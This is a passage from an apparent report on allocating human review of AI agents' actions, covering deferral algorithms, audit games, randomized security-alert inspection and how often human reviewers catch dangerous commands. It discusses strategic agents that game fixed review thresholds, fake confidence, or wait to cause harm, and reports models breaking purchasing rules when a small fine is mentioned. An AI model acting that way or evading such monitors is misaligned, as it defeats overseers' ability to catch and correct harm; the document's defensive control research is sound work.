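When seven cases are waiting, the system keeps an answer that is probably wrong, because sending it for review would do more harm than the error. Earlier in the day the cut-offs are the same or lower, because a new case may also delay cases that haven't arrived yet.

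The expert's speed strongly affects both the cut-off and the system's accuracy. In a simulation with somewhat different costs, when the expert finished a case in 20% of rounds, the cut-off averaged 27% and the system as a whole answered 77% of questions correctly. When the expert finished a case every round, the cut-off rose to 87.5% and the system answered 99% correctly. The queue averaged less than one case at both speeds. A short queue therefore doesn't prove that a company has enough reviewers, because the rule may be keeping it short by accepting bad answers.

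### Learning only from reviewed cases

At the start, the company doesn't know *a* for any confidence level. It can learn only from reviewed cases, and those results arrive late.

A simple average can be badly wrong under these conditions. Suppose the AI is right half the time at some confidence level. There is a one in eight chance that its first three reviewed answers are all right. If they are, the average is 100%, so the system stops deferring cases at that level and never gets the reviews that could correct the figure.

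KL-PBD avoids this by using a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably compatible with the reviews so far. If a share *p* of *n* reviewed answers was right, the estimate is the smallest *q* for which

*n* × kl(*p*, *q*) ≤ log *T* + log log *T*,

where *T* is the number of rounds and kl(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). This last quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. Over 100,000 rounds, the right-hand side is about 14. If every reviewed answer has been right, the estimate is then 1% after 3 reviews, 50% after 20 and 87% after 100. Three lucky answers no longer end the reviews, and with a cut-off of 69% the system needs 39 right answers in a row before it accepts one.

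The algorithm works as follows.

1. Before any reviews, set the estimated accuracy at every confidence level to zero.
2. At the start of each round, add the results of any finished reviews and recalculate the estimates.
3. Treat the estimates as the true accuracies, and work backwards from the last round to find *M* for the current queue.
4. Defer the new case if *e* × (1 − estimated accuracy) exceeds *M*, and accept the AI's answer otherwise.

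Early on, this mostly means deferring too much, which produces the missing information. But a low estimate for the AI also makes future reviews look more valuable, which raises *M* and can lead the system to accept a case it should have sent to the expert.

The researchers measure *regret*, the expected extra loss compared with the best policy that knows every accuracy from the start and works with the same queue. They prove two bounds on regret for *K* confidence levels and *T* rounds. If every accuracy is at least *γ* away from any cut-off that would change the decision, regret is O(*K* log *T* / *γ*). Without that condition, it is at most about √(*KT*), ignoring logarithmic factors. When *T* grows a hundredfold, from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the logarithm grows by half and the square root grows tenfold, so the bound on regret per round shrinks in both cases. They also prove that no algorithm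 can do much better in general.

The guarantee is weak at the scale of the tests. With 100,000 cases spread evenly over 21 confidence levels, the full worst-case bound on regret is about 23,000, or 0.23 per case, which is nearly the fee for reviewing every case. Actual regret was far lower in the simulations that varied the expert's speed, at between 81 and 301 over 50,000 rounds, or at most 0.006 per round.

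### Tests on mathematics and medical questions

The main tests used three sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K has 8,792 school mathematics problems. NuminaMath has harder competition problems, and the researchers used 9,184 of them. MedMCQA has 187,005 multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Two small Qwen language models answered each question 20 times, and the researchers then simulated the expert and the queue.

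On the mathematics problems, agreement among the 20 answers was a fair guide to accuracy. A rule that treated 90% agreement as 90% accuracy did about as well as KL-PBD over 100,000 rounds. On the medical questions, agreement was a poor guide. Even when all 20 answers matched, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. The same rule had 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+, a less cautious version of KL-PBD. Learning from reviews therefore matters most when the AI's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, and a company may not know in advance whether that is the case.

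KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret for every combination of model and question set, sometimes a quarter of the original's. The bounds above were proven for the original, which was more conservative than necessary in these tests. Versions that did not account for the queue generally did much worse, except when the expert finished every case before the next one arrived.

All of this assumes that the experts are always right. If they aren't, the system learns the wrong accuracies. Suppose the AI is right 60% of the time at some level and the reviewer notices only half of its errors. The recorded accuracy will then be 80%. With a cut-off of 69%, the system will eventually accept all answers at that level, although it should defer them. More reviews won't help, because the pessimistic estimate corrects for chance but not for errors the reviewer consistently misses. This is a serious gap for harmful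 actions, because missed harm looks exactly like harmless work.

### Queue length as the price in content moderation

Social media platforms face the same problem on a much larger scale. In the second quarter of 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose a deferral rule that sends a post to review only if the expected benefit exceeds a threshold that rises with the length of the queue.

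A platform can't leave a post in limbo, so the AI decides at once whether to keep or remove it. The rule then decides whether to send it to a reviewer as well, who can reverse the decision. The AI knows only the post's type. If half the posts of some type are harmful, each with a cost of 1 per period, and removing a good post costs the same, then either decision loses 0.5 per period on average. If 5% are harmful, keeping them loses 0.05. Let *r* be this loss per period and *ℓ* the number of periods for which the post matters. The rule sends the post for review when

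*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ number of posts of that type already waiting,

where *β* is 1/√(*K* × the longest lifetime) and *K* is the number of types.

With two types and a lifetime of 100 periods, *β* is about 0.07. The rule admits a post of the uncertain type if no more than three are waiting, and a post of the 5% type only if none are waiting. When reviewers fall behind, the queue grows and the rule becomes stricter without anyone resetting a threshold. Reviewers work on whichever type has the largest product of queue length and review speed, taking its oldest post first.

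Lykouris and Weng compare the proposed rule with two simpler policies in a setting where one post arrives per period and a reviewer can finish half of them. If the AI decides everything, the reviewer sits idle. If every post goes to review, the queue grows until posts expire before anyone reads them. Under both policies, the average loss beyond that of an idealised benchmark grows in proportion to the lifetime of a post. Under the proposed rule, it grows with the square root of that lifetime, so if posts last 100 times as long, the extra loss rises about tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

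When the platform has to learn how harmful each type is, a common approach is to be optimistic about the value of reviewing an unfamiliar type, so that the system tries it and learns. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which this fails. Half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but a video matters for only 1/96 as long as a text post. The videos start to arrive when many text posts are already waiting. Even on the most optimistic estimate, reviewing a video is worth little at that moment, so the queue for text stays longer and reviewers never reach the videos. With no data on videos, the system estimates their average harm as zero and keeps them all on the platform.

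Reviewing one more text post is the better use of the next few minutes, but that choice ignores how much a single reviewed video would improve decisions about every later video. The solution is a separate queue for learning, which holds at most one post at a time and which reviewers always serve first. A post enters it only if the system still can't tell whether its type does more harm than good. With many types, the system can also predict harm from features that posts share, so reviewing one type improves the estimates for others.

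KL-PBD doesn't need a separate queue because its single queue has a fixed limit. If the queue holds eight cases, at most eight results can be outstanding, so reviewers can't postpone cases at one confidence level indefinitely. KL-PBD plans ahead using estimates of how often cases arrive and how fast experts work. The content-moderation rule needs neither estimate, so it may suit a company whose workload changes unpredictably. However, the rule's benchmark assumes that reviewers read admitted posts without delay, whereas KL-PBD's benchmark is subject to the same queue as KL-PBD itself.

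Both methods can learn from reviewed cases because the system chooses them by type or confidence level alone, so the reviewed cases of a type resemble the rest of that type. If a company's monitor picks out the most suspicious cases within a type, the reviewed cases no longer resemble the rest, and the company can't tell from those reviews alone how much harm is in the cases the monitor passed over.

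## Routing when the AI may act against the review

A deferral rule works because the AI makes the same errors whether or not anyone will check them. But a strategic AI can take the rule into account when it chooses what to do. The company then has to work out what the rule would let through if the AI knew the rule, and data on past errors may not be enough to tell.

### Assumptions that no longer hold

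Deferral rules often start from the AI's own confidence. KL-PBD, for example, grouped answers by how often 20 attempts at the same question agreed. Agreement is informative when a model is trying to answer correctly, because its answers tend to vary more on hard questions. But a strategic system can choose how confident to appear, just as it chooses its answers, so high confidence is no reason to skip a review. The company can still treat low confidence as a reason to add one.

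Past error rates also become much less useful. Suppose reviewers have read 1,000 randomly chosen database changes and found no harm. If harmful changes are accidents, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of changes are harmful. That calculation assumes the next change comes from the same pool as the sample. A system waiting for a more important occasion to cause harm would have left the same clean record, and reading another 1,000 routine changes wouldn't distinguish it from one that causes harm only by accident. KL-PBD's pessimistic estimates don't help, because they correct only for chance variation in the sample.

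An AI can also plan around a fixed rule. If the company reviews only the actions that score above 70, an action that scores 65 will certainly go unread. This does limited damage when errors are accidental, because they fall on both sides of the threshold wherever it is set.

The company also has to set its review rates together instead of deciding each case separately. When an AI only makes mistakes, sending one receipt to the bookkeeper doesn't change its errors on the others. But reviewing one type of action more often makes the other types more attractive to a strategic AI. The company can aim to limit the loss from whatever the AI might choose to do, but it can't aim for the lowest average loss, because it doesn't know how often the AI will attempt deliberate harm.

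### Two actions and one review

Suppose an agent takes two actions, A and B, and a reviewer has time to check only one. She always recognises harm in the action she checks and can stop it. Unchecked, a harmful A does 10 units of damage and a harmful B does 2.

Suppose the agent's errors are accidents, and that A goes wrong 1% of the time, with a loss of 10, while B goes wrong 10% of the time, with a loss of 2. Reviewing A saves 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 on average, and reviewing B saves 0.10 × 2 = 0.20. Under deferral, the company therefore always reviews B, and its expected loss is the 0.10 from A. But an agent that meant harm and knew this rule would use A, and the company would lose 10.

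Always reviewing A is safer, since the most the agent could then do is cause a loss of 2 through B. The company can do better still by leaving the choice to chance. If it reviews A with probability *p*, the expected loss is 10 × (1 − *p*) when the agent uses A and 2 × *p* when it uses B. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal:

10 × (1 − *p*) = 2 × *p*, so *p* = 5/6.

The expected loss is then 1.67 whichever action the agent picks. The agent would do better with B if *p* were higher and with A if *p* were lower.

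| Rule | Expected loss if errors are accidents | Worst expected loss if harm is deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Always review B (deferral) | 0.10 | 10 |
| Always review A | 0.20 | 2 |
| Review A with probability 5/6 | 0.18 | 1.67 |

The mixed rule does better than always reviewing A in both columns. Compared with deferral, it does 0.08 worse when errors are accidents and 8.33 better in the worst case.

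The agent may know the odds, but it must not know the result of the draw before it acts. The company could roll a die after the agent has submitted both actions, and review B only on a one. It needs a new roll each time, because a repeating cycle of five As and one B would give the same long-run rates but let anyone who noticed the pattern predict the next review.

### The audit game

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) describes a general version of this problem. Its main example is a hospital that checks whether employees had good reason to open patients' records. The defender, here the hospital, can audit one of several targets. It commits to a probability of auditing each, and the adversary learns these probabilities and attacks whichever target suits it best. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. Assuming that the adversary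 knows the probabilities follows the computer security principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its method secret.

The defender also chooses a fine *x*. If the adversary attacks a target that the defender audits with probability *p*, the adversary expects

*p* × (gain if audited − *x*) + (1 − *p*) × (gain if not audited),

and the defender expects

*p* × (value if audited) + (1 − *p*) × (value if not audited) − *a* × *x*.

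The last term is the harm that harsh punishments do to the hospital whether or not anyone breaks the rules, such as making the workplace fearful.

The best probabilities depend on which target the adversary will attack, but that depends on the probabilities. Blocki and colleagues therefore solve a separate optimisation problem for each target. They assume that the adversary attacks that target and find the defender's best probabilities and fine, on the condition that no other target would suit the adversary better. The defender then uses the best of these solutions.

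To apply the method to A and B without a fine, suppose the company still loses 10 or 2, but the agent values harm through A at only 4 and harm through B at 2.

1. Assume the agent uses A. That requires 4 × (1 − *p*) to be at least 2 × *p*, so *p* can be at most 2/3. The company's loss, 10 × (1 − *p*), is then at least 3.33.
2. Assume the agent uses B. Now *p* must be at least 2/3, and the company's loss, 2 × *p*, is at least 1.33.

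The second solution is better, so the company reviews A slightly more than two thirds of the time. Knowing what the agent wants reduces the loss from 1.67 to 1.33. But if the company is wrong, and the agent values A as much as the company fears it, the agent will use A and the loss will be about 3.33. A company that is unsure of its agent's aims should assume that the agent values each kind of harm as much as the company fears it, and so should again review A 5/6 of the time.

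A fine can remove the agent's reason for deliberate harm as well as limit the loss. Suppose the agent values A at 10 and B at 2, is fined *x* if caught, and can also do nothing, which Blocki and colleagues represent with a dummy target worth zero. Doing nothing is at least as good for the agent as using A if the company reviews A with probability 10/(10 + *x*) or more, and at least as good as using B if it reviews B with probability 2/(2 + *x*) or more. With one review, the company can meet both conditions once *x* reaches about 4.5, by reviewing A 69% of the time and B 31%. A slightly larger fine would make doing nothing the agent's best choice, even though the fine is less than half of what the agent could gain through A.

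The fine makes the best policy harder to compute because it multiplies the review probabilities. If the defender fixes the fine, each problem becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly, so the defender can try many values in turn. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) does this for defenders with several audits to assign, some of which can cover only certain targets. For instance, if only one security analyst can judge three permission changes and she has time for one, the review probabilities for those changes can't add up to more than 1. With 200 targets and 100 audits, a desktop computer took 81 minutes to try 200 values of the fine. Without a fine, it solved a game with 3,000 targets and 500 audits in 28 minutes.

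Blocki and colleagues suggest grouping similar targets, for example with celebrities' records in one group and ordinary patients' records in another. The invented company could likewise group its 10,000 daily actions into database changes, payments and file edits, instead of setting a separate probability for each action.

### Keeping to the promised rate

The audit game assumes that the defender keeps its commitment. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse what happens when nobody commits. One AI model, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, decides which answers to check. Both models adjust to the rewards they receive.

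Suppose the solver gains 1 from every bad answer, whether or not the auditor catches it, and pays a separate penalty of 4 for each one that is caught. The auditor earns 10 for catching a bad answer, pays 1 for each audit, and loses another 2 if the answer it audits was good. In equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, which gives

audit rate = 1/4 = 25%, and

share of good answers = (10 − 1)/(10 + 2) = 75%.

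Doubling the solver's penalty from 4 to 8 lowers the audit rate to 12.5%, but the solver still gives good answers 75% of the time.

A company can deter more bad answers with the same penalty by committing to an audit rate in advance. With a penalty of 4, a good answer is always the solver's better choice if the rate is above 25%. But audits then find nothing, so a manager looking for savings may cut them.

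Deterrence also depends on what the audited party has seen. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a firm that has gone a long time without an audit doesn't know whether the inspector is unwilling or too busy. If the firm comes to believe that the inspector can't carry out audits, even an inspector who is trying their hardest deters it very little. A company with more flagged outputs than its reviewers can check could end up in the same position, so it shouldn't promise a review rate that its staff can't maintain.

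### Random review of security alerts

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) applied this reasoning to security alerts, which analysts usually read in order of priority. In each period, ordinary users set off alerts of several types, and an attacker's actions set off more. The attacker knows which alerts are waiting, which ones analysts inspected in the past, and the policy for choosing among them, but not which alerts the policy will draw at random in the current period. If analysts inspect any alert from an attack, the attack fails.

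The policy decides how many alerts of each type to inspect, and analysts then pick at random within the type. Suppose 100 alerts of one type are waiting, an attack set off five of them, and analysts inspect 20. The chance that they miss all five is

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 = 32%.

If the attack had set off only one alert, the chance of missing it would be 80%.

A full policy must specify an action for every possible mix of waiting alerts, and there are too many mixes to list. Tong and colleagues therefore started with a simple policy for each side and worked out each side's best random mixture of the available policies. They then trained one neural network to find the attacker's best reply to the defender's mixture, and another to find the defender's best reply to the attacker's. They added both replies to the available policies and repeated the process until neither side could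 gain much, which took fewer than 15 rounds.

The first test used Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector, on recorded network traffic with seven kinds of attack. After the researchers scaled up the traffic to resemble a larger network, there were about 92,000 false alerts every half hour. In one of the main comparisons, analysts could inspect 1,000 alerts, close to the invented company's budget of 1%. The computed policy did 50% better than dividing inspections evenly among alert types, which itself did much better than following Suricata's built-in priorities.

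The fixed order did worst partly because analysts rarely reached some types of alert, and an attacker who knew the order could rely on that. It also missed easy chances to catch attacks because it doesn't adjust to how many alerts of each type are waiting. If an attack sets off several types of alert and one of them is rare that day, analysts can check most alerts of that type with little effort.

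In the second test, on credit-card fraud, the computed policy typically beat the alternatives by at least 25%. But when the attacker simply chose the most damaging frauds first, an older game-theoretic method did 8% better with a small inspection budget and 13% better with a large one. With the large budget, however, a more careful attacker could make the older method nearly 18% worse. The computed policy gives up some performance against a crude attacker to protect against a capable one, much as the mixed rule for A and B gives up 0.08 under accidents.

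Misjudging how many attacks the attacker could carry out worsened results by only about 5% in the first test and less than 10% in the second. But the researchers knew the kinds of attack in advance and had replayed them to count the alerts each one set off. A company overseeing AI agents has no comparable list of the harmful things its agents might do. For a company, the more robust finding is that even a crude random division of reviews did better than a fixed order against an attacker who knew the policy.

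### When many agents respond at once

A company may run hundreds of agents, while the games above have a single adversary. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study an authority that audits a large population. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency can't verify every claim, so it commits to a probability of auditing each type of claim. A person who makes a false claim expects

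payment − audit probability × penalty.

Suppose half of the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming the larger payment is 4. At an audit probability of *p*, a false claim yields 2 − 4 × *p* on average, which is more than the honest payment of 1 whenever *p* is below 25%. Just above 25%, everyone tells the truth. In Das and colleagues' version, crossing this threshold raises the agency's payoff per applicant from 0.25 to nearly 1.88.

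At an audit rate of exactly 25%, lying and honesty have the same payoff. Das and colleagues assume that whenever several outcomes are possible, the agents settle on the one worst for the agency, so at 25% the whole lower group lies. The agency therefore has no exactly optimal rate and should audit slightly more than a quarter of the higher claims.

A fixed number of audits creates a further problem, because each claim is less likely to be audited as more people claim the larger payment. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants and 200 audits. If everyone is honest, 500 people claim the larger payment and each faces a 40% chance of an audit, so a false claim is worth only 0.40. If everyone claims the larger payment, the chance falls to 20% and a false claim is worth 1.20. Either situation can persist. Das and colleagues prove that an agency needs more than a certain number of audits, here 250, to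 rule out the second. If everyone is honest, it will use only about 125 of them and will need the rest only if false claims increase.

The hypothetical company would likewise be safer if it promised to review a share of each type of action rather than a fixed number. To keep that promise on a busy day, it would need to have reviewers on call or turn off some agents when the reviewers fall behind.

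Higher penalties can replace some audits. If the penalty doubles to 8, the necessary audit rate falls from 25% to 12.5%. In the researchers' simulations, higher penalties reduced auditing and made both the agency and society better off. The agency can commit to its audit rate, unlike the auditor in Agarwal and colleagues' game. But the model assumes that an audit always reveals a false claim. Das and colleagues leave unreliable audits to future work, along with populations small enough for one agent's choice to matter.

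### What an AI has in place of a fine

A hospital employee wants to keep her job, but it isn't clear what an AI model has to lose. The company can stop a harmful action, withdraw permissions, stop using the model or retrain it. Stopping the action prevents the harm even if the model doesn't care about any of these measures. The 1.67 for A and B is the worst result across all the agent's choices, so it holds even for an agent that ignores penalties. As Blocki and colleagues note, an audit game without a fine is an ordinary security game. Results that depend on deterrence, such as the fine of 4.5 and the 25% audit rate, hold only if the agent responds to incentives.

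Training is the closest equivalent to a fine. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small programming system based on Qwen2.5-7B, in which one model wrote code and another checked it. A separate program adjusted the rewards for both throughout training. In their tests, this reduced made-up or wrong answers by 52% compared with the best alternative method. On a separate set of programming problems, it reduced them by 32% compared with a fixed reward for correct answers. They trained both models together so that the one writing code couldn't learn to exploit the weaknesses of a fixed checker.

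"Incentive" here means only that training makes a behaviour more likely, not that the model thinks about rewards. The comparison with a fine is therefore limited, because a fine affects a person who anticipates it, while training changes a model after it has acted. Training may have little effect on an act so rare that the model never attempts it during training.

A company could instead tell its agents about the consequences of their behavior. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes giving each agent a budget, bonus terms and a level of authority that depends on its record, and summarizing these in its instructions. The design also assigns audits at random, on the grounds that predictable audits are no better than none for an agent that exploits the rules.

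Some evidence suggests that current models don't respond to stated penalties as the theory predicts. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. When the instructions said that the law required a certified supplier, ten models chose one every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400.

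| Model | Complied, no fine mentioned | Complied, small fine mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |

Compliance fell in seven of the twelve models and stayed at 100% in the other five. If the models were only weighing gains against penalties, adding a penalty could not have made them comply less. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, where parents picked their children up late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw the fine as a price.

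Punishment also had little effect on models in another setting. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), people playing a group game contributed about twelve more units of play money in the final round when players could punish one another. AI agents at every model size tested contributed slightly less when punishment was available.

Neither experiment involved a strategic system in the sense that matters for AI control. In Okamoto and colleagues' tests, 96% of the violations came with stated reasoning that mentioned the rule, so the models mostly weren't hiding what they did. A system with settled aims might respond to penalties more consistently. But models differed widely, so announcing a penalty shouldn't lead a company to reduce its reviews, at least until it has tested how its own model reacts.

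### When one missed act is enough

The value of catching an agent also depends on what it has already done. Suppose the company withdraws an agent the first time it catches the agent in a deliberate harmful act. If the company reviews a share *p* of such acts, an average of (1 − *p*)/*p* succeed before the first catch. That is 99 acts when *p* is 1%, one when *p* is 50%, and 0.2 when *p* is 5/6.

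Even the lowest of these rates might be acceptable for padded expense claims, because each one does little damage and the company will eventually find out and can recover some of the money. But if an agent tries to destroy the only copy of a customer database, reviewing such acts five times out of six still leaves a one-in-six chance that the first attempt succeeds, and withdrawing the agent afterwards would not restore the data.

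The formula for A and B accounts for higher stakes. If the harm through A were 10,000 instead of 10, the company would review A with probability 10,000/10,002, or almost always. But if the harm through B were also 10,000, the company could review each only half the time, and the agent would have an even chance of causing a disaster. No choice of probabilities can fix that, so the company would need to add a second reviewer or take away the agent's permission to do one of the two things.

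### Combining the two approaches

Most companies will face both kinds of error and won't know how common the deliberate kind is.

| | Learning to defer | Audit game |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's errors | Accidental, and unaffected by the rule | Chosen in response to the rule |
| Main evidence | The AI's confidence and past errors | The harm each type of action could do |
| Aim | Lowest average loss | Lowest loss from the agent's best choice |
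| Form of the rule | A fixed cut-off for each case | A review probability for each type, with a hidden draw |
| Result for A and B under accidents | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Worst result for A and B | 10 | 1.67 |
| Main weakness | Leaves some harmful actions certain to go unread | Spends reviews on harm that may never be attempted |

Even a small chance of deliberate harm justifies the mixed rule for A and B. Each percentage point of review that the company moves from B to A raises the expected loss by 0.001 if errors are accidents and lowers it by 0.1 if the agent is attempting harm through A. Moving reviews to A, up to a 5/6 share, is therefore worthwhile once the chance of a deliberate attempt in a given pair of actions exceeds about 1%. If deliberate harm through A could cause a loss of 1,000, the break-even chance would be about 0.01%.

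Since a company can rarely estimate that chance, it could instead decide how large an expected loss it will accept from one deliberate act. Call this limit *V*. If missing an act of some type costs *L*, the company has to review that type with probability at least

1 − *V*/*L*,

and types with *L* below *V* need no minimum. Suppose the invented company's 10,000 daily actions include 20 permission changes that could each cost $100,000 and 50 releases of billing code that could each cost $30,000, and none of the others could cost more than $1,000.

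| Accepted loss per deliberate act | Checks on permission changes | Checks on billing code | Checks left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 14 | 0 | 86 |
| $10,000 | 18 | 33 | 49 |
| $1,000 | 20 | 48 | 32 |

Lowering the limit from $10,000 to $1,000 takes 17 more checks and cuts the worst case to a tenth. If the company drew its remaining 32 checks at random from the other 9,930 actions, the worst case would fall only from $1,000 to about $997. Those checks are more useful on the cases its trusted monitor ranks highest.

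A rule for the whole budget could therefore work as follows.

1. Block any action for which a single miss would be a disaster, or have a person review it every time.
2. Give every other type its minimum review probability, and draw the cases at random once the agent can no longer change them.
3. Spend the remaining checks where they avert the most expected harm per minute, using the trusted monitor's scores and, for honest mistakes, the record of past errors.
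4. Let scores and good records add reviews, but never let them take a type below its minimum.

The fourth step may be stricter than necessary when the monitor is good. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) models providers who run AI systems for others and lose a deposit if caught cheating. In one example, the necessary rate of random audits was 37% when audits ignored suspicious results. It fell to 14.5% when suspicious results led to more audits, and to zero when audits responded even more strongly to them. A company should be wary of eliminating random audits, because its protection would then depend entirely on the monitor, and its AI agents have no deposit to lose.

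The minimums also assume that a reviewer recognises harm whenever she sees it. If she recognises only 80% of harmful permission changes, a deliberate one will cost the company $20,000 on average even if she reviews every change.

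## How well human reviewers catch harmful actions

Even an 80% recognition rate may be optimistic. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test in which people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the invented company's reviewers stopped the same share, a deliberate permission change that could cost the company $100,000 would cost it $86,400 on average, even if they reviewed every change. Whether the 13.6% rate applies to these reviewers depends on who took part in the test and what they were doing.

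### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

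The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers approved. It allowed only 6 of the commands that testers stopped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. People who review this way add very little to a good monitor because they also miss most of the commands it misses.

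Testers also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't report the size of each group or how the timing of the dangerous prompt was chosen. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50, so some of the drop may reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

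With more than a thousand testers, chance would move the overall rate by only about two percentage points in either direction. The larger uncertainty is whether the rate would hold in real use. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the test environment, so a developer whose own project is at risk might look harder. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and even more testers might have missed disguised ones. Anthropic was studying its own product just before making it the default, and it published no false alarm rate for either side of this comparison.

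Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many do so by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in a thousand were harmful. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more telling because it shows that they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot harm.

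### How developers supervise agents at work

Studies of ordinary work also describe people approving actions less carefully with repetition. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. The finding that experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically may therefore reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines as well as growing trust.

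Many users bypass approval prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that approves certain shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

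For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. Most put considerable effort into instructions and planning before the agent started. They rarely watched it work, partly because they gave it small tasks that finished quickly, and they did most of their checking at the end.

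The developers often took shortcuts in that final check. They skimmed the agent's summaries, accepted code that had passed its tests, and assumed that the agent had followed its plan. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another ran the same prompt through two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although AI models often make the same mistakes. Careful review also took a lot of work. The developers found the agent's code harder to follow than their own, and each time they asked for a correction, they had to check the whole result again in case the agent had changed something else.

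Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these shortcuts are necessary adaptations rather than laziness. I think that is right for a developer with a deadline, who has to weigh an hour of checking against an hour of other work. It also means that her detection rate is a poor guide to how much a full-time reviewer could catch.

### Reviewers whose job is to look

The invented company's reviewers have several advantages over the testers. Reviewing is their only task and they have six minutes for each case, whereas an approval prompt interrupts a programmer who wants the agent to carry on. They can learn what harmful actions look like and ask a colleague about a doubtful one. They also gain nothing by approving. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends keeping the reviewer's role separate from that of anyone who benefits from the approval. Their disadvantage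 is that the reviewers may not know what the user wanted.

Radiologists offer a rough comparison, because they also spend their day looking for something that most cases don't contain. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses a curve from a 1997 mammography study by Cowley and Gale. Radiologists' rate of correct recall, which is close to a detection rate, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. The 66% rate was still nearly five times the testers' average. But radiologists train for years on a task with well-known signs of disease, and nobody has comparable training in recognising harmful actions by AI agents.

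Even trained people miss things because those things are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) cites experiments on this effect. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people often miss rare items in visual searches, and in 2013 that newly trained airport screeners do too. Someone who almost never finds anything may stop looking sooner, or want stronger evidence before raising an alarm.

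If the effect carries over from images to logs and commands, a good monitor may make reviewers better at recognising harm as well as saving them time, because it raises the share of harmful cases they see from 0.1% to 6%. Random audits don't improve recognition in this way, because reviewers see harmful actions so rarely that they may well stop expecting them.

*Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) summarises research in laboratories, radiology and baggage screening in which people who had found one target became worse at finding the others. A reviewer who spots a leaked password on the third step of a session may therefore overlook a deleted backup on the thirtieth. The company could ask a second person to read the rest of any session in which the first reviewer finds harm.

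Computer security analysts read queues of mostly false alarms, so research on their work should provide the closest evidence. Axelsson, Erbacher, and Uetz and colleagues count or rank alerts, but none of them measured how often an analyst recognises a real attack. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of medical alerts to support the idea that acceptance rates shift with fatigue. That supports the general worry about too many alerts but doesn't give a detection rate the company could use.

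A reasonable catch rate for the invented company's reviewers is therefore between the testers' 13.6% and perhaps 70%, which is within the radiologists' range. The company's monitor places 6 of the day's 10 harmful actions among the 100 that people read.

| Reviewers recognise | Harmful actions caught a day | Harmful actions missed a day |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| 70% | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 100% | 6 | 4 |

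At the lowest recognition rate, improving the monitor would hardly help. Even if it put all 10 harmful actions in the queue, the reviewers would catch only 1.4 a day. If their recognition rate rose to 70%, they would catch three times as many with the existing monitor.

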